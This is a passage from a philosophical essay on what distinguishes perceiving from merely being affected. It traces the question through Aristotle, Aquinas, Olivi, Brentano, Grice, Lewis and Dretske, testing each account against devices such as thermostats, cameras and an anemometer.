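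It is fairly reasonable to supply the missing words, since Aristotle used them less than a page earlier and writers often shorten a phrase the second time. Roreitner's objection is perhaps best taken as a reason to check whether the sentence makes sense without them. He thinks it does if we stress the word "of". On this reading, a plant can't receive a form that still belongs to the object. The sun's heat becomes the plant's own heat, and nothing in the plant is then the heat *of the sun*. This is close to Matthen's reason for saying that plants sense gravity but don't perceive it, which was that they needn't treat it as something outside themselves.

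Roreitner notices that in Aristotle's wax analogy, the wax receives the golden signet, not merely its shape. Wherever the letter goes, the owner's signet is present on it, as if the owner were speaking to the reader, while the gold stays on the owner's finger. So the matter left out is the object's, as the literalists say, but it is still the matter of the form that the perceiver has received. The perceiver's own matter never acquires that form as a quality.

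### How an organ could take in heat and stay as it was

Roreitner's account of what happens in the organ keeps this from being little more than a way of talking. In *The Flesh and Bones of Perception*, Roreitner (2025) objects that Caston makes us choose between an organ that becomes materially like its object and one in which nothing material happens. There could instead be a material process that leaves no likeness in the material.

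He finds the process in Aristotle's remarks about the "mean" at the end of II.11, the chapter on touch. Flesh is neither very hot nor very cold, and Aristotle says that we feel only things that are hotter or colder than we are. What lies in the middle can tell the extremes apart because, relative to each extreme, it becomes the other. Similarly, the eye must be neither white nor black to see both.

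On Roreitner's interpretation, the mean counteracts what acts on it, as well as being the neutral starting point that many readers take it to be. When a hot object acts on the organ of touch, the organ produces an equal effect in the opposite direction and so stays in the middle. The size of this reaction measures the heat. A balance scale works in roughly the same way. If you put apples in one pan, you can find their weight by adding weights to the other until the beam returns to level.

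On this account, an organ can go on feeling the same heat because it doesn't become equally hot, and it has no change to reverse when the object goes away. The account also explains what Aristotle says about excess. Fire is too hot for the organ to counterbalance, so it destroys the organ's balance, and this failure is itself a warning to withdraw. The plant can't counterbalance heat, so it warms up.

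The account fits touch best. For hearing, Roreitner mentions Roberto Grasso's suggestion that the air in the ear could cancel an incoming sound, as one wave cancels another of the same frequency and opposite phase. It is harder to say what would counterbalance a colour. Aristotle is also inconsistent about where the balancing would happen. Some of his remarks suggest that it happens in the eye, and others that the heart does it for all the senses. He treats the tongue sometimes as the organ of taste and sometimes only as a medium. Roreitner admits that the physiology is unclear, but says this is true on every interpretation.

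Something also has to set the size of the reaction. Aristotle says in II.4 that the soul is a cause of perceiving, just as it is of growth. But if the soul must match the heat exactly, it seems it must already know how hot the object is. The theory would then explain perceiving by an earlier act of perceiving.

Roreitner answers this by comparing perception with nutrition. A fire grows as long as it has fuel, whereas an animal's body grows to a certain size and then maintains itself. The nutritive soul, the capacity to feed and grow, is responsible for this. It keeps the body in its natural condition, which requires different things after a long run, during an illness and after a wound. The soul therefore adjusts each process to the body's present state, without knowing anything. Aristotle makes a similar point about crafts when he says that art does not deliberate. The perceptive soul could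 control the organ's reaction in the same unthinking way, only faster and more precisely.

This seems a good reply to the charge of circularity, since many systems, such as thermostats, keep something constant without being aware of it. But the better the reply works, the more we need to explain why the organ's balancing is perception when so much other balancing isn't. People sweat in hot rooms while they are asleep. Aristotle said that plants have no mean, but some, including the sacred lotus, have something like one, since they keep their flowers warm in cold air.

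### Explaining "as the object's", or repeating it

Roreitner says that staying in balance is the goal of nutrition but only a means of discriminating in perception. When someone tastes bile, her tongue has to keep its balance for her to identify the bile as bitter. Whether bile is good to eat is a further question, although animals no doubt have taste largely because it helps them tell what is good to eat.

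That distinction is real, but it is unclear what "discriminating" means here. It might mean only that the organ reacts differently to different qualities, as even a thermostat does. Or it might mean picking out the bitterness as belonging to the bile, in which case the explanation already includes what it was supposed to explain.

Roreitner seems to accept the second meaning. He says that the soul makes the measurement "explicit", so that it emerges as the presence of the object's quality in the perceiver. He also says that the balancing amounts to discrimination solely because the perceptive soul governs it. But a test he sets elsewhere makes this explanation look doubtful. An account of perception must not imply that a glass of water sees the coloured things around it, and we can't rescue an account that implies this by adding that water has no perceptive soul. Aristotle defines each capacity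 of the soul by what it does, so we have to know what perceiving is before we can say which things have the capacity for it.

The glass of water poses no problem for his account, because water lets colours through without measuring them. The sleeper and the lotus are harder cases. He would say their balancing isn't perception because no perceptive soul directs it towards discrimination, but this seems little different from the answer he ruled out.

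He could reasonably say that Aristotle never tried to build perception from parts that have nothing to do with perceiving, and that he himself denies any such reduction. On those terms, counterbalancing explains how a body could respond exactly to a quality without acquiring it, which neither Sorabji nor Burnyeat explains. But the mechanism doesn't account for the phrase "as the object's". The organ reacts to what reaches it, and two different objects can have the same effect on it. The size of the reaction therefore doesn't show which object was there, or even whether the effect came from an object rather than from a change in the organ.

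### What each reading would require of a sensor

On a literalist reading of Aristotle, a perceiver takes on the quality it perceives. A thermometer easily meets this condition, because its bulb takes on the temperature of the room, as a stone would. A camera chip fails it, because the chip doesn't turn red when it faces a red apple, while a sheet of instant film would come closer to seeing. This ranking is strange, which gives us another reason to doubt that a copy of the quality is what perceiving requires.

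Burnyeat finds no physical changes in Aristotle's account of seeing. On his reading, the perceiver must be a living animal body of the right sort, to which colours simply appear. A sensor works by undergoing physical changes, so an engineer trying to build something that sees would have no mechanism to copy. Examining a device more closely wouldn't show whether it sees, since there would be no process to look for.

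Existing sensors meet Caston's condition more easily than the others. A colour camera measures red, green and blue light separately. If a patch of apple sends it six times as much red light as green, a simple chip collects roughly six times as much charge behind the red filter as behind the green one, although nothing in the chip is red. A file may then store the ratio as a pair of numbers. Because the condition is only necessary for perceiving, Caston needn't say that the camera or the file sees.

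Roreitner's account of the sense organ is harder to satisfy. A camera chip builds up charge while the shutter is open and has to clear it before the next picture, so for that moment it has made the effect its own, rather as the plant does with heat. But some sensors do hold themselves steady. In one kind of anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind, an electric current keeps a thin wire hot. When wind cools the wire, a circuit immediately sends more current to bring it back to the same temperature, and the extra current shows how fast the air is moving. When the wind drops, so does the current, and the wire is as it was before.

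This device counterbalances what acts on it to measure it rather than to preserve itself, though that purpose is its maker's. Few people would say that the device feels the wind. If it does not, then an organ could do everything physical that Roreitner describes and still not receive the cold as belonging to the wind.

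## Aquinas on intentional reception, and why scented air does not smell

Aristotle ends *On the Soul* II.12 by asking whether smells, colours and sounds can affect things that can't perceive them (424b3–18). One reason to doubt it is that a smell is just what someone can smell, so perhaps all it can do is make something smell it. Another is that when thunder splits a tree, the air that comes with the thunder does the damage, rather than the sound. But heat and flavours certainly affect lifeless things, and Aristotle suggests that smells and sounds affect some bodies too, those that, like air, have no firm boundaries of their own. The air around something smelly, for example, takes on its smell.

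If odours affect both air and noses, Aristotle has to explain what smelling is besides being affected. Translators disagree about his one-sentence answer. In Smith's version, the air becomes perceptible because the odour acts on it only for a moment, and smelling is "an observing of the result produced". In Arsenault's version (*Aristotle on Perception at a Distance*, 2026), smelling is simply perceiving, while the affected air readily becomes perceptible. Smith's wording suggests that someone who smells a cheese observes an effect the cheese has had, but the Greek has only the ordinary verb for perceiving.

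Editors also disagree about whether the word *kai*, "also", belongs before "perceiving". If it does, smelling is a way of being affected, but also something more. Without it, the sentence could mean that smelling is perceiving *instead of* being affected, which would suit Burnyeat's view that perceiving involves no bodily process. Arsenault finds that use of the passage surprising, because he thinks Aristotle's general point is that odours have ordinary bodily effects whether or not anyone smells them. He seems right about the earlier lines, but they don't settle what happens in a nose. On any reading, "smelling is perceiving" names the difference between the nose and the air without explaining it.

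### Two colours in one place

Later philosophers tried to say more, partly because of a problem about contraries that also troubled literalism. Whatever tells white from black seems to need both colours at once.

The air raises a similar problem. If one person looks at a white wall and another at a black door, their lines of sight may cross, and the air at the crossing has to pass on both colours. Băltuță points out in *From Intentionality to Immateriality* that yellow paint on a red wall turns the wall orange. If colours changed the air in the same way, they would mix there and we would see nothing clearly.

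Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, argued that contraries exclude each other only in something that receives them as matter receives a quality. He held that neither the air nor the eye receives colours in that way. This made room for the idea that a thing can have a form in two ways. Arsenault notes that later commentators such as Philoponus went further and tended to read Aristotle as if what happens in the medium were hardly material at all.

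In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas turned the idea into a general distinction. When fire heats water, the heat has natural existence in the water, and the water becomes hot. When a red apple affects the air and then the eye, red has what Aquinas calls intentional existence in them, and neither turns red. ("Intentional" here does not mean "deliberate".) The usual medieval word for an object's form as received by a medium, sense organ or intellect is "species".

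Aquinas argues that if colours existed naturally in the air, we could not see a white thing and a black thing through the same stretch of it. De Haan explains in *Simon and Maritain on the Vocation of Species in Media* that heat entering cold water drives out the cold, whereas a species drives nothing out of the air or the eye.

### Having the form of another thing

Aquinas uses this distinction to say which things can perceive or know. Pasnau (1997), in *Theories of cognition in the later Middle Ages*, finds the clearest statement in a discussion of whether God has knowledge (*Summa theologiae* Ia 14.1). Nobody can observe God the way people observe themselves seeing and thinking, so Aquinas needed a general account of cognition, which includes both perceiving and thinking. He says that things without cognition have only their own form, whereas a thing with cognition is suited to have the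 form of another thing as well.

In the early fourteenth century, William of Ockham quoted this statement and objected that things without cognition can also receive something from another thing, as water on a stove receives heat. Aquinas can't reply that the water receives no form, because he thinks every change of quality is the reception of a form.

Aquinas can reply that the water receives heat in the wrong way. At Ia 78.3 he says that perceiving requires a "spiritual" change, through which an intention of the perceptible form comes to be in the sense organ. If natural change were enough, every natural body would perceive whenever it altered. Pasnau therefore restates the criterion: something is a cognizer if and only if, besides having its own form, it is suited to receive the forms of other things intentionally. On his reading, "intentional" here means only that the recipient gets the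 form of a quality without coming to have that quality. Pasnau thinks that "spiritual" and "immaterial" mean the same in most of these passages.

The repaired criterion excludes the stone and the plant in the sun, which only get hot. It is harder to apply to a hand that gets warm as it feels warmth. Aquinas holds that every sense except sight involves a natural change, and that feeling warmth also requires a spiritual change. But he describes the spiritual change only by saying what it is not. Pasnau accepts this, and thinks Aquinas was reasonable to leave the details open. With sight, we can at least check that something has happened in the eye and that the eye hasn't turned red, but with the warm hand, our only evidence of a spiritual change is that the person feels warmth, which is what the change is supposed to explain.

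### Air and cables

The air is a more serious problem for the repaired criterion. Aquinas says repeatedly that species exist intentionally in the medium as well as in the sense organ, and he has good reason to, since colours pass through air without colouring it. But then the air between a person and an apple has its own form and also receives the apple's colour intentionally, so by that criterion it is a cognizer, as Ockham also noticed.

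Like the air, a cable that carries a picture from a camera to a screen takes on a pattern that corresponds to the red of an apple without turning red. It can also carry a picture of a chessboard without being black and white. Băltuță compares the colour in the air to a coded message in a telephone. Unlike the air, a memory card keeps the picture after the camera has moved on. If intentional reception were enough for perceiving, the card might go on perceiving the chessboard for as long as it stored the picture.

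Martin Tweedale concludes that Aquinas contradicted himself without realising it, because he had inherited a confused tradition of reading Aristotle. Paul Hoffman thinks that Aquinas took intentional reception to be necessary for cognition but not sufficient. That would remove the contradiction, but Pasnau finds it hard to reconcile with the texts. Aquinas says that having other things' forms is what distinguishes cognizers from everything else, and says much the same in several places. If Hoffman is right, we still need to know what else a cognizer must have.

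Pasnau's own solution is to accept most of the awkward conclusion. He points out that things can be more or less suited to receiving forms. Air does the same sort of thing as an eye, but is so badly suited to it that Aquinas doesn't count air as cognitive. The kind of form a thing can have matters, rather than the number. Air receives unorganised details, such as a vibration of a certain frequency in a certain place. The senses turn a shifting field of colour into solid objects that last through time and movement. A sheep that sees a wolf also senses danger, and a human being can form a general concept of wolves. God, at the top of the scale, has the forms of all created things.

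By this standard, a memory card, like the air, is not cognitive, because it merely stores what the camera sends. Pasnau thinks a computer might be cognitive to some extent if it structured its data. Aquinas could still have ranked the computer below human beings, since he held that only something non-physical can think in universal concepts.

O'Callaghan (2002), in *Aquinas, Cognitive Theory, and Analogy*, objects that this reading gives God, human beings and air the same capacity, differing only in degree. He argues that, for Aquinas, we apply the word "cognition" to God and human beings by analogy, and don't apply it to air. An analogical word has different but related senses, as when we call both a person and a meal healthy. O'Callaghan is probably closer to what Aquinas believed about God, but his point helps less with air, because a theory of how the word works doesn't explain what air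 lacks that makes it wrong to apply the word to it.

Pasnau's reading has another difficulty. An animal that perceives a solid object from patches of colour does something the air doesn't do at all, so the difference between them isn't just that the animal receives forms better. If the senses are cognitive because they organise what they receive, then organising is the criterion for cognition. Intentional reception would still matter as a precondition, since an eye that had to become every colour it saw could not keep many colours apart.

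### Does air just lack the power to perceive?

Many readers would say more simply that the air has no power of sight or smell. Băltuță quotes a definition by Dominik Perler under which a cognizer must have a natural power to grasp a form as well as the ability to receive it intentionally. Tellkamp (2006), in *Aquinas on Intentions in the Medium and in the Mind*, similarly argues that intentions in the medium are not cognitive and that the sense powers are the proper recipients of perceptible forms.

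This is surely true, but it may be circular. A sense power is a power to perceive, and grasping a colour by sight is seeing it. Unless we can recognise the power in some other way, we have said only that air doesn't perceive because it lacks the power to perceive.

Appetite might give us another way to distinguish perceiving from merely responding. Aquinas thinks that everything has appetites in a broad sense, such as fire's tendency to rise, but fire has only one fixed tendency. A sheep wants different things depending on what it perceives, so it may be happy to graze until it sees a wolf. Pasnau says that these variable appetites seem to belong to just about the right things. Simple calculators don't have them, but a computer that could change its aims in response to new information might.

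Aquinas explains an animal's variable appetites by its cognition, so he can't also explain its cognition by its appetites without circularity. Someone who isn't committed to his theory could avoid the circle by describing the sheep's changing behaviour without mentioning cognition. But this would replace Aquinas's criterion, which is about how a system receives forms, with one about what the system does with them.

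### Is a "spiritual" change physical?

The word "spiritual" suggests that something non-physical happens in the eye, and Hoffman reads Aquinas this way. He holds that receiving a perceptible form is an entirely incorporeal change in a bodily organ, and he relies on a passage where Aquinas puts perceiving halfway between material existence and the fully immaterial existence of things in the intellect. On this reading, when someone hears a bell, her inner ear vibrates, and her hearing is a non-physical event that happens alongside the vibration.

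Sheldon Cohen, Tweedale and Pasnau read Aquinas as holding that perceiving is wholly physical. Pasnau cites the commentary on *On the Soul*, where Aquinas explains that a form exists differently in a sense organ than in the object because the organ's *material* disposition is different. Pasnau also asks what a non-physical species could be the form of, since Aquinas says the organ receives the species and the organ is a body.

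Some of Pasnau's best evidence comes from Aquinas's discussion of how one angel knows another. Aquinas says the knower has a species of the other angel in its intellect. This species has intentional existence, while the angel itself has natural existence. Both are non-physical, so the difference between natural and intentional existence can't be the difference between physical and non-physical existence.

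The physical reading seems more likely. Hoffman can still point to passages where Aquinas denies that the operations of the sensory soul involve a change in bodily qualities. Pasnau thinks Aquinas meant only the qualities of the four elements (hot, cold, wet and dry), but he doesn't argue for this at any length.

Who is right makes no difference to the case of the air, because Aquinas uses the same words to describe what happens in the medium and in the organ. If "spiritual" means non-physical, then something non-physical happens in the air as well.

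Băltuță's own proposal has the same problem. She argues that for cognition a form must exist immaterially as well as intentionally, and that a thing is more cognitive the more immaterial its forms are. This separates the air from the intellect, which Aquinas thought had no bodily organ. But when she lists the ways redness can exist, she describes redness in the air and redness in a perceiver's eyes identically, as an intentional and immaterial form in a material thing. She can say that the form in the eye is more immaterial, but then the eye and the air differ only in degree, as they do for Pasnau.

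### Olivi on attention

Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan about twenty years younger than Aquinas, thought that accounts of this kind overlooked the obvious role of attention. Sounds reach a sleeper's ears just as they reach those of someone awake, but the sleeper doesn't hear them. Someone absorbed in one thing may fail to notice another right in front of her. Olivi concluded that an impression on the senses is never enough for perception, and that the perceiver must already have directed her attention to the object. He compared an inattentive sense to a shapeless lump of iron, and an attentive one to the same iron beaten into a sword.

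Olivi's condition excludes the air because air attends to nothing. His argument also has an advantage over the appeal to sense powers, because it keeps the stimulus the same and varies only the perceiver's state. Anyone can ring a bell and compare how someone asleep and someone awake respond.

Aquinas agrees that every cognitive power needs attention to act. His example is someone looking so hard at something that she doesn't hear what people say. But he also says that a sense's being affected *is* its sensing, and Pasnau finds it hard to see how both claims can be true. If being affected were all there is to hearing, the person in the example would hear every word that reached her ears.

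Aquinas adds that a loud enough sound can draw her attention. The sound must affect her before she attends to it, and affect her more the louder it is. Perhaps she hears it faintly all along, in which case hearing doesn't require attention. Olivi would have to say instead that her ears respond to the loudness before she hears anything, and that this first effect is no more a perception than the sound's effect on the air.

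Pasnau objects that appealing to attention doesn't explain much. He says we might as well explain the air's lack of cognition by its lack of a soul. Olivi describes attention as a "virtual or intentional" turning of the power towards its object, which isn't much clearer. If attending just means letting some inputs through and blocking others, then a radio attends, because its aerial picks up many stations and its tuner passes on one. Olivi clearly means more, since attention has to be directed at the object. But then he needs to explain how a hearer attends to a bell when only the movement of the air reaches her ear.

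### In the air but of the bell

Plotinus raised a problem of this kind in the third century AD. When a distant fire warms the air and the air warms us, we feel the warm air, not the fire. If an apple affects the air and the air then affects our eyes, it seems we should see only the air next to us.

Arsenault answers on Aristotle's behalf that heat doesn't depend on its source in the way that colours, sounds and odours do. Any body can be hot, so the air near a fire becomes hot in its own right. Only a body with boundaries of its own can have a colour, sound or odour in the way that an apple, a bell or a cheese has one. Air has no such boundaries, so these objects can affect it but can't make it coloured, ringing or smelly in that way, and their effects on it continue to depend on them. The bell's sound is in the air but is *of* the bell, just as a lunar eclipse is in the moon but of the earth.

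He compares this to the way a drinking glass gives its shape to the water inside it. All of this is physical. When someone claps, for instance, the sound is something like a vibration in the air, though the hands didn't first have that vibration and then copy it into the air. Arsenault thinks that because the sound still depends on what made it, it lets us hear the clapping itself and not merely infer that someone clapped.

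Lingering smells are an awkward case for this account. After somebody eats the cheese, the fridge may still smell of it, although no cheese is left for the odour to depend on. Arsenault doubts that we are still smelling the cheese, but he admits that the matter is unclear and that Aristotle expresses no explicit view.

The account plausibly explains why we perceive the distant thing and not the medium, but it makes it harder to explain why we perceive and the air doesn't. Roreitner suggested that a perceiver receives a quality as the object's, whereas a plant in the sun makes the heat its own. But if Arsenault is right, scented air doesn't make the odour its own either. The odour in the air is already the cheese's before anyone smells it, and the air still smells nothing. It seems that a state can belong to a distant object in this sense without being a perception of it.

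De Haan explains the same problem in terms of purpose. Following the twentieth-century philosopher Yves Simon, he says that things send their species into the medium for the sake of potential knowers, and not for the sake of the species themselves. The air would then only carry the species to a knower, so we shouldn't expect it to perceive them. This explanation fits a cable well, since people make cables to carry signals to other people, but it is harder to believe of the smell of a swamp that no animal has ever been near.

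### Brentano's mark of the mental

In 1874 Franz Brentano used the medieval idea to separate the mental from the physical. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has the "intentional inexistence" of an object, and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. "Inexistence" here means existing *in* something, not failing to exist. When someone sees, loves or wants a thing, that thing is in some sense contained in the seeing, loving or wanting. He credits Aquinas with this idea in a footnote.

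Aquinas thought that what we perceive exists in us intentionally, but he thought that colours also exist intentionally in the air, which is physical and has no mind. If Brentano meant by intentional inexistence what Aquinas meant by intentional existence, then intentional inexistence isn't a mark of the mental. Pasnau concludes that Brentano misread Aquinas.

A defender of Brentano could say that he meant more than this. According to Băltuță, he thought that the content of a mental phenomenon is always given in someone's consciousness, and nothing is given to the air in that way. This would save his claim, but consciousness would then distinguish mental phenomena from what happens in the air, since an object can be in the air too. This reading would also imply that the person with blindsight has no mental phenomenon corresponding to the objects she guesses at so well, if she really isn't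 conscious of them. Brentano might accept that, but he would need to argue for it.

Philosophers now usually use "intentionality" to mean having representational content, rather than a way of existing. In this sense, it is no longer obvious that the air has intentionality, because a representation can be inaccurate and it is doubtful whether the colour in the air can be. For example, hot air above a road makes a distant tree look bent, but the air does not misrepresent the tree.

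The picture on a memory card is a harder case, because we call a photograph inaccurate when the camera's settings make a green tree look blue. We can say this because people use photographs to find out what things look like. If nobody ever opened the file, the card would still hold a pattern of electric charge that the tree helped to cause, but it is hard to see what would make that pattern a mistake.

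## Right causes, information and function

A tree can be a cause of both the pattern on a camera's memory card and the experience of someone looking at the tree. In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to explain perceiving by saying which causal connections count as perceiving. They started with people, who plainly have experiences, and later turned to simpler systems.

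### The object has to be a cause

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argued that a woman may seem to see a clock on the shelf in front of her, where there is one, and still not see it. An expert could be stimulating her brain so that she would seem to see a clock even if the shelf were empty. If nothing changes for her when somebody takes the clock away, the clock had no part in producing her experience, so she didn't see it. Grice also imagines a man who seems to see a pillar where there is one. Unknown to him, a mirror in front of that pillar is showing him a different one that looks the same. He sees the pillar in the mirror and not the one behind it, apparently because only the first affects how things look to him.

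But something can help cause an experience without being perceived. The sun and the woman's own eyes help cause her experience of the clock, and she sees neither of them. The philosopher H. H. Price had proposed that we perceive the things that make a difference to only some of our impressions. If the sun grew dim, everything would look different to her, but if the clock changed, only part of the scene would. Grice replies with a case in which, on a dark night, a separate hidden torch lights each of several objects. If someone tampers with one torch, only one object looks different, but nobody sees the torches.

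Grice's own solution is to point to clear examples. An object must cause the experience in the kind of way in which your hand, when you look at it in good light, makes it look to you as if a hand is there. Grice can leave specialists to find out what kind of way that is because, as Hyman points out in *The Evidence of our Senses*, he is explaining the concept of perceiving that people already have, and they can use it without knowing anything about retinas. Grice adds that if we doubted whether a creature with peculiar sense organs could see, we might well ask a specialist to compare its organs with the human eye, though he doesn't say how similar they would have to be.

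### Matching by luck

The hardest cases for Grice are those where the object causes a matching experience by the wrong route, known as a deviant causal chain. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, describes a wizard whose spell makes the person in front of him hallucinate at random. By chance, the person hallucinates a wizard casting a spell. In another case, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. One day he happens to face such a landscape in bright sunshine. Neither person sees what is in front of them.

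We could exclude these cases by requiring the normal process in human eyes and brains, but Lewis thinks this would exclude too much. He imagines a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain. If it gave a blind person experiences that matched her surroundings, he says, she would see. Whether someone sees also doesn't depend on how often the process works. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, and its owner would see then. A very lucky person might have accurate hallucinations for years without seeing.

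What matters, according to Lewis, is what would have happened if the scene had been different. If the blind man had faced a sunny street, he would still have seemed to see the landscape. Lewis therefore requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many groups, that meets two conditions:

1. Any scene in the class would cause a visual experience that closely matched it.
2. Any two scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

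Lewis includes the second condition because seeing is a capacity to tell things apart. In pitch darkness, the same experience would match a great many scenes because it has so little content. He allows some exceptions. A person can see even though a powerful laser would have blinded her at once, and even though a hypnotist has made sure that any Martian would look to her like a black cat, provided no Martian is there. The condition can also be met to different degrees, so a crude prosthetic eye may give its owner something that is neither clearly sight nor clearly blindness.

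Lewis found one case hard. A man's eyes are working normally, but a censor is ready to ensure that he has one particular experience, whatever is in front of him. The scene happens to produce that experience anyway, so the censor does nothing. Lewis says the man doesn't see, because he would have had the same experience whatever the scene, and so can't tell one scene from another.

Le Catt (1982), a pen name of Lewis's, replied in *Censored Vision* that the man clearly does see. Suppose he is looking at a red apple, and the censor checks the light entering his eye but can intervene only later, in the brain. If the apple had been green, the signal in his optic nerve would have been different. If that signal had been different while the light stayed the same, the censor would not have intervened, and the man's experience would have been different too. So his experience depends on the scene step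 by step, even though it doesn't depend on it overall.

Le Catt's verdict seems right about this occasion, since the apple produces the experience in the usual way and the censor never acts. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* similarly argues that the causal theory needs causes that produce their effects, not merely ones that make a difference to them. But Lewis is right that the man has lost an ability, because he would fail if someone tested his sight by changing the scene.

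### An experience is already there

Both theories start from a person to whom things look some way. Grice describes her as having a sense-impression, and his theory specifies which objects it lets her perceive. That doesn't help us decide whether a thermostat or a bee perceives anything, because we don't know whether either has sense-impressions.

A good digital camera has the pattern of dependence that Lewis's condition for seeing requires, since its picture matches the scene and different scenes would have produced different pictures. The camera fails the condition only if its picture isn't a visual experience, and the condition gives no way to decide whether it is one. Lewis claims only that his condition is sufficient for seeing, and he sets aside blindsight and other possible cases of seeing without visual experience as unclear.

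For Lewis, visual experience is a state that depends on the scene and affects what the person believes about it. Its content is roughly that of the beliefs it tends to produce. To find out whether a bee has visual experiences, we would then have to know whether it has beliefs. That is no easier to settle, and Dennett and Bennett disagreed even about whether a thermostat has beliefs.

### What a metal strip carries information about

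Fred Dretske tried to start further back. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, asks why people are sources of meaning when television sets, which also process information, are not. If information existed only where someone interpreted it, it could not help to answer that question. So he defines it by probabilities and laws of nature. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

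P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. In words, the signal makes it certain that *s* is *F*, and it wasn't certain before. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, there must be some.

The background knowledge matters because two people can learn different things from the same signal. In Dretske's example, a chess player learns that a knight isn't on a certain square. If she already knows that only one of the other squares it could have reached is unoccupied, she also learns where it is.

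In a thermostat, the signal is the bending of the metal strip. Suppose the strip closes the switch when it cools below 18°C. If everything is working, a closed switch makes it certain that the strip is below 18°C, and that the room is too, because the air sets the strip's temperature. The closed switch therefore carries both pieces of information. Dretske says one is nested in the other, as the information that someone is pressing the doorbell is nested in the sound of the bell.

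This follows from a rule he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The principle is one of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.91 were enough. A closed switch could make it 0.91 probable that the strip was cold, and a cold strip could make it 0.91 probable that the room was cold. The probability of a cold room given a closed switch could then be as low as 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold, so information would be lost even though each link passed it on. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske is mistaken to require certainty, though he doesn't consider the mistake fatal to the general plan.

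The requirement is demanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the room is warm half the time and that a lamp shines on the strip for one hour in twenty, whatever the room's temperature. The switch is open whenever the room is warm or the lamp is on, so it is open 52.5 per cent of the time. The probability that the room is warm when the switch is open is 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.95. An open switch therefore never carries the information that the room is warm, even when the lamp is off. A closed switch still carries the information that the room is cold, since the lamp can only heat the strip.

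Dretske could answer that the lamp's being off is a "channel condition", something we treat as fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. Similarly, we assume that the spring in a voltmeter won't go soft. If we had to rule out every conceivable failure, no signal would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted the air in it. The answer is fair, but he admits that the choice of what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Someone who keeps a reading lamp next to the thermostat could reasonably choose differently.

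Whatever we decide about the lamp, the definition gives no reason to say that the thermostat detects how warm the room is rather than how warm its own strip is. The same problem arises with people. When someone looks at a tree, her brain carries information about the tree, the light from it and the state of her retinas, but she sees only the tree.

### Photographs and sentences

On Dretske's view, perceiving depends not only on carrying information but also on how a system codes it. A photograph of an apple and the sentence "That is an apple" can both carry the information that something is an apple. The photograph also shows the apple's colour, its size and the orange beside it, so Dretske says that it carries the information in analog form. The sentence carries it in digital form because it conveys only that information.

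Dretske classes perceptual experience as analog. When you see a duck, an internal state codes information about it in analog form, and this information is available to the parts of the mind that form beliefs. You recognise the duck only when you extract the information that it is a duck and discard the rest. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. Dretske also says that he, his small daughter and his dog can all see a daisy, though his daughter sees it only as a flower and he doesn't know what the dog sees it as.

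When the vision-language model outputs "tree", it does something like recognising, which on Dretske's account is not where seeing happens. If the model sees anything, it does so at an earlier stage, where it still has the details of the photograph. But the photograph has those details too, and it sees nothing. To distinguish an experience from a photograph, Dretske would have to say that the experience prepares information for forming beliefs, whereas the photograph only stores it.

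The thermostat fits the scheme fairly well. When the room is at 15.2°C, the exact curve of the strip carries the information that the room is below 18°C along with more precise information, while the closed switch carries only the information that it is below 18°C. So the strip codes this information in analog form and the switch turns it into digital form. Dretske wouldn't be very worried by this, since he accepts that thermometers and radios have a trace of what makes states mental. He thinks we differ from them in how we process and use information. A child who learns what birds are comes to give the same response to birds of many colours and shapes, seen from many angles, whereas the thermostat's switch responds only to the bending of the strip.

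### Information cannot be false

Now suppose the lamp keeps the heating off in a cold room. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that the room is warm only if the room *is* warm, so the thermostat can't be wrongly registering the room as warm. False information, he says, is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The open switch still carries the information that the strip is warm, which is true.

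The same problem affects any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, it represents that there is a cat or a small fox, so it is true. Every apparent mistake adds another item to the things the belief is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

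Dretske already had a partial solution in 1983. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker got it wrong, because the function of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. He thought learning gives brain states functions in a similar way. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a state in her brain responds to birds. If she then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she is using a state that developed to carry information about birds, so she misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird. But he offered this as an account of belief, and it left unclear how an experience could be inaccurate, as when a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

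### What a state is supposed to indicate

In later work, Dretske extended the idea of a job to representation in general. A state *indicates* a condition if the condition holds and, given the channel conditions, the state guarantees it. A state *represents* a condition if its function is to indicate it. A state can represent something that isn't the case because a thing can fail to carry out its function, as when a diseased heart fails to pump blood. The later definition of indicating also leaves out *k*, because a theory of how minds arise can't presuppose a knower.

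Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander use a historical notion of function. Neander defines a body part's function as what parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for such parts. Some philosophers instead define a part's function as its current contribution to a larger system. That makes malfunction harder to explain, since a heart that has stopped pumping no longer makes that contribution.

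Dretske applied his proposal to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the simplified version that philosophers use, the bacteria live in the sea in the northern hemisphere and can't survive in water with much oxygen. The earth's magnetic field there slopes down towards the north, so the magnets direct the bacteria to the oxygen-poor mud at the bottom. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die.

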